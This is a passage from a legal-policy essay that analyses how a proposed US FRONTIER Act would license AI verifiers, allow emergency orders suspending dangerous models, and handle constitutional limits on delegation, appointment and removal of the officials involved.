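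A regulator must take more care when taking a licence away than when refusing one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without considering whether he might have been at fault. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a hearing on that point before he lost his licence. Mark and Scher infer that an AI developer would normally get a hearing too, except in an emergency. In 1908, for example, the Court let Chicago officials seize poultry they considered rotten without first giving its owner a hearing.

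Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire, so that developers do not gain an indefinite right to them. Expiry would help less than they expect, because the Administrative Procedure Act keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time.

### Verifiers with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would require licences for the independent verification organizations that very large developers would have to hire, but not for the models themselves. An applicant would submit a plan listing its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

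The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the plan proved misleading, the methods became obsolete, or models the verifier had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps including some trivial ones.

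Giving a private body power over other companies raises a constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind every other producer. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rule-makers' interests might conflict with those of the companies they bound. Congress then revised the scheme so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or alter. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission.

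Courts still ask whether the government has the final say over a private body's work. The challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) also objected that a private company calculates the figures behind the telephone levy. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and decides on the final figures. Courts have had more trouble with a private authority that Congress created in 2020 to regulate horse racing. In 2022, a federal appeals court found the authority's rulemaking power unconstitutional because the FTC could do little to change its rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to change them, but in 2024 the same court objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish people. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the first court and one of the others to reconsider in light of *Consumers'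 Research*.

The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act look safe by comparison. They could not make general rules, fine a developer or stop a release. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for their assessments, could order a new assessment at any time, and could revoke their licences. A verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, but no clause requires it to adopt them. The verifier could refer violations to the Attorney General, who would decide whether to sue.

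The verifier's strongest power would be access to a developer's records and systems. A developer that withheld any that were "reasonably necessary" for an assessment would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. Here too, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would have to persuade a judge to impose it. The bill is less strict with verifiers. It forbids them to lie in their reports but sets no fine for doing so, and it protects them from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The threat of losing their licence would therefore have to be the main deterrent.

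The constitutional answer would change if Congress made a verifier's approval a condition of releasing a model, because a private company could then keep a product off the market, as a licensing agency does. Congress would need to let the developer appeal to the Under Secretary, who should have power to overturn the verifier's decision. The verifiers' independence would address the concern in *Carter Coal* about rivals regulating one another, but government control would still be necessary.

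### Stopping a model in an emergency

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce, not the Under Secretary, the power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development, deployment or internal use, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model. It could also be narrow, for example by blocking certain users until the developer added a safeguard. The process would work as follows:

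1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is present or impending. He gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
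4. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary may issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on fresh findings.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

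The bill protects developers better than export law protected Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer might never get ordinary court review. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could end without that review. Delayed review would also weaken the government's position if a court decided that releasing a model is speech, since prompt access to a judge is one of the usual safeguards.

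Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. Officials might avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger to national security, and a court would then have to determine their real reason.

These orders could not replace rules, because section 8 would let the Secretary make one developer fix one dangerous model but not make every developer run cyber tests. Most of the information he would need before acting would come from the bill's reporting duties and the verifiers' assessments. By the time a risk is imminent, a developer may have published the model's weights, and no order can recall every copy. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill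 but asked for more power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Drug law again offers a comparison. In 1962 Congress let the health secretary suspend approval of a drug at once if it posed an imminent hazard to public health. No secretary used the power until 1977, when Joseph Califano suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug. Until then, the FDA used its ordinary powers to refuse or withdraw approval of drugs.

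| | Licensing models | Licensing verifiers | Emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the statute must contain | A ban on acting without a licence, grounds for refusal, conditions, a penalty, a hearing and an appeal | A duty to hire a verifier and give it access, plus agency control over the verifier | A trigger, a time limit, a penalty and court review |
| Would a US court imply the power? | Very unlikely | Unlikely, though an agency may hire its own outside experts | Very unlikely |
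| Could it work without general rules? | Yes, if the statute sets usable criteria | Only if the statute sets the licensing standards itself | Yes, but only for one company at a time |
| Main legal risk | Free speech, especially if the standards are vague | Too much power in private hands | A suspension with no prior hearing and little court review |
| In the July FRONTIER Act? | No | Yes | Yes |

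### Who may appoint the official in charge

How a regulator's head is appointed can also determine whether its rules are valid. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for "principal" officers but lets Congress allow department heads to appoint "inferior" ones without it. The FRONTIER Act has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. A developer could argue that the Under Secretary is a principal officer, because the job includes writing rules for a whole industry, and that the rules are void because the appointment was invalid.

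Before *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), Patent Office judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could cancel a patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their decision. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not have this much unreviewable power, and gave the Office's director the power to review the judges' decisions.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services health insurers must cover without charge. The health secretary appoints its members. The Court held, 6–3, that they are inferior officers because the secretary can remove them at will and review their recommendations before they take effect.

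An official whom the Senate has not confirmed can issue binding rules, provided that a confirmed superior controls the work. The Commerce Secretary could probably dismiss the Under Secretary at any time, since the bill sets no limit on removal. But the bill does not say that the Secretary may review the Under Secretary's rules or licensing decisions, although it expressly gives the Secretary the final decision on emergency orders. A challenger could argue that the omission was deliberate. A court would probably infer that the Secretary has ordinary supervisory power within the department, but a sentence allowing the Secretary to review and reverse the Under Secretary's decisions would remove the doubt.

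Requiring Senate confirmation would also work. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues, so President Trump would need some Democratic votes for his nominee.

### Who may remove them

Congress used to give some regulators more independence by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional for FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority counted issuing binding regulations as executive power, which the president must be able to control by removing the people who use it.

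On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and stresses that the governor had not had a chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission could hardly claim a similar history.

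Congress could still create a bipartisan commission, but the president could probably fire any member who voted for a rule he disliked. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, held that EU law required Germany to keep ministers out of its energy regulator's decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. Either requirement would slow the commission down, which is a serious drawback because its cyber tests may need to change every year.

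The decision matters less for the Under Secretary, who would already work inside a department that the president controls. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove an inferior officer appointed by a department head. In practice, the president could tell the Commerce Secretary to remove the Under Secretary, and dismiss the Secretary for refusing. But if Congress orders the Under Secretary to issue rules within 180 days, firing that official does not cancel the duty, and a court can enforce it against whoever holds the job.
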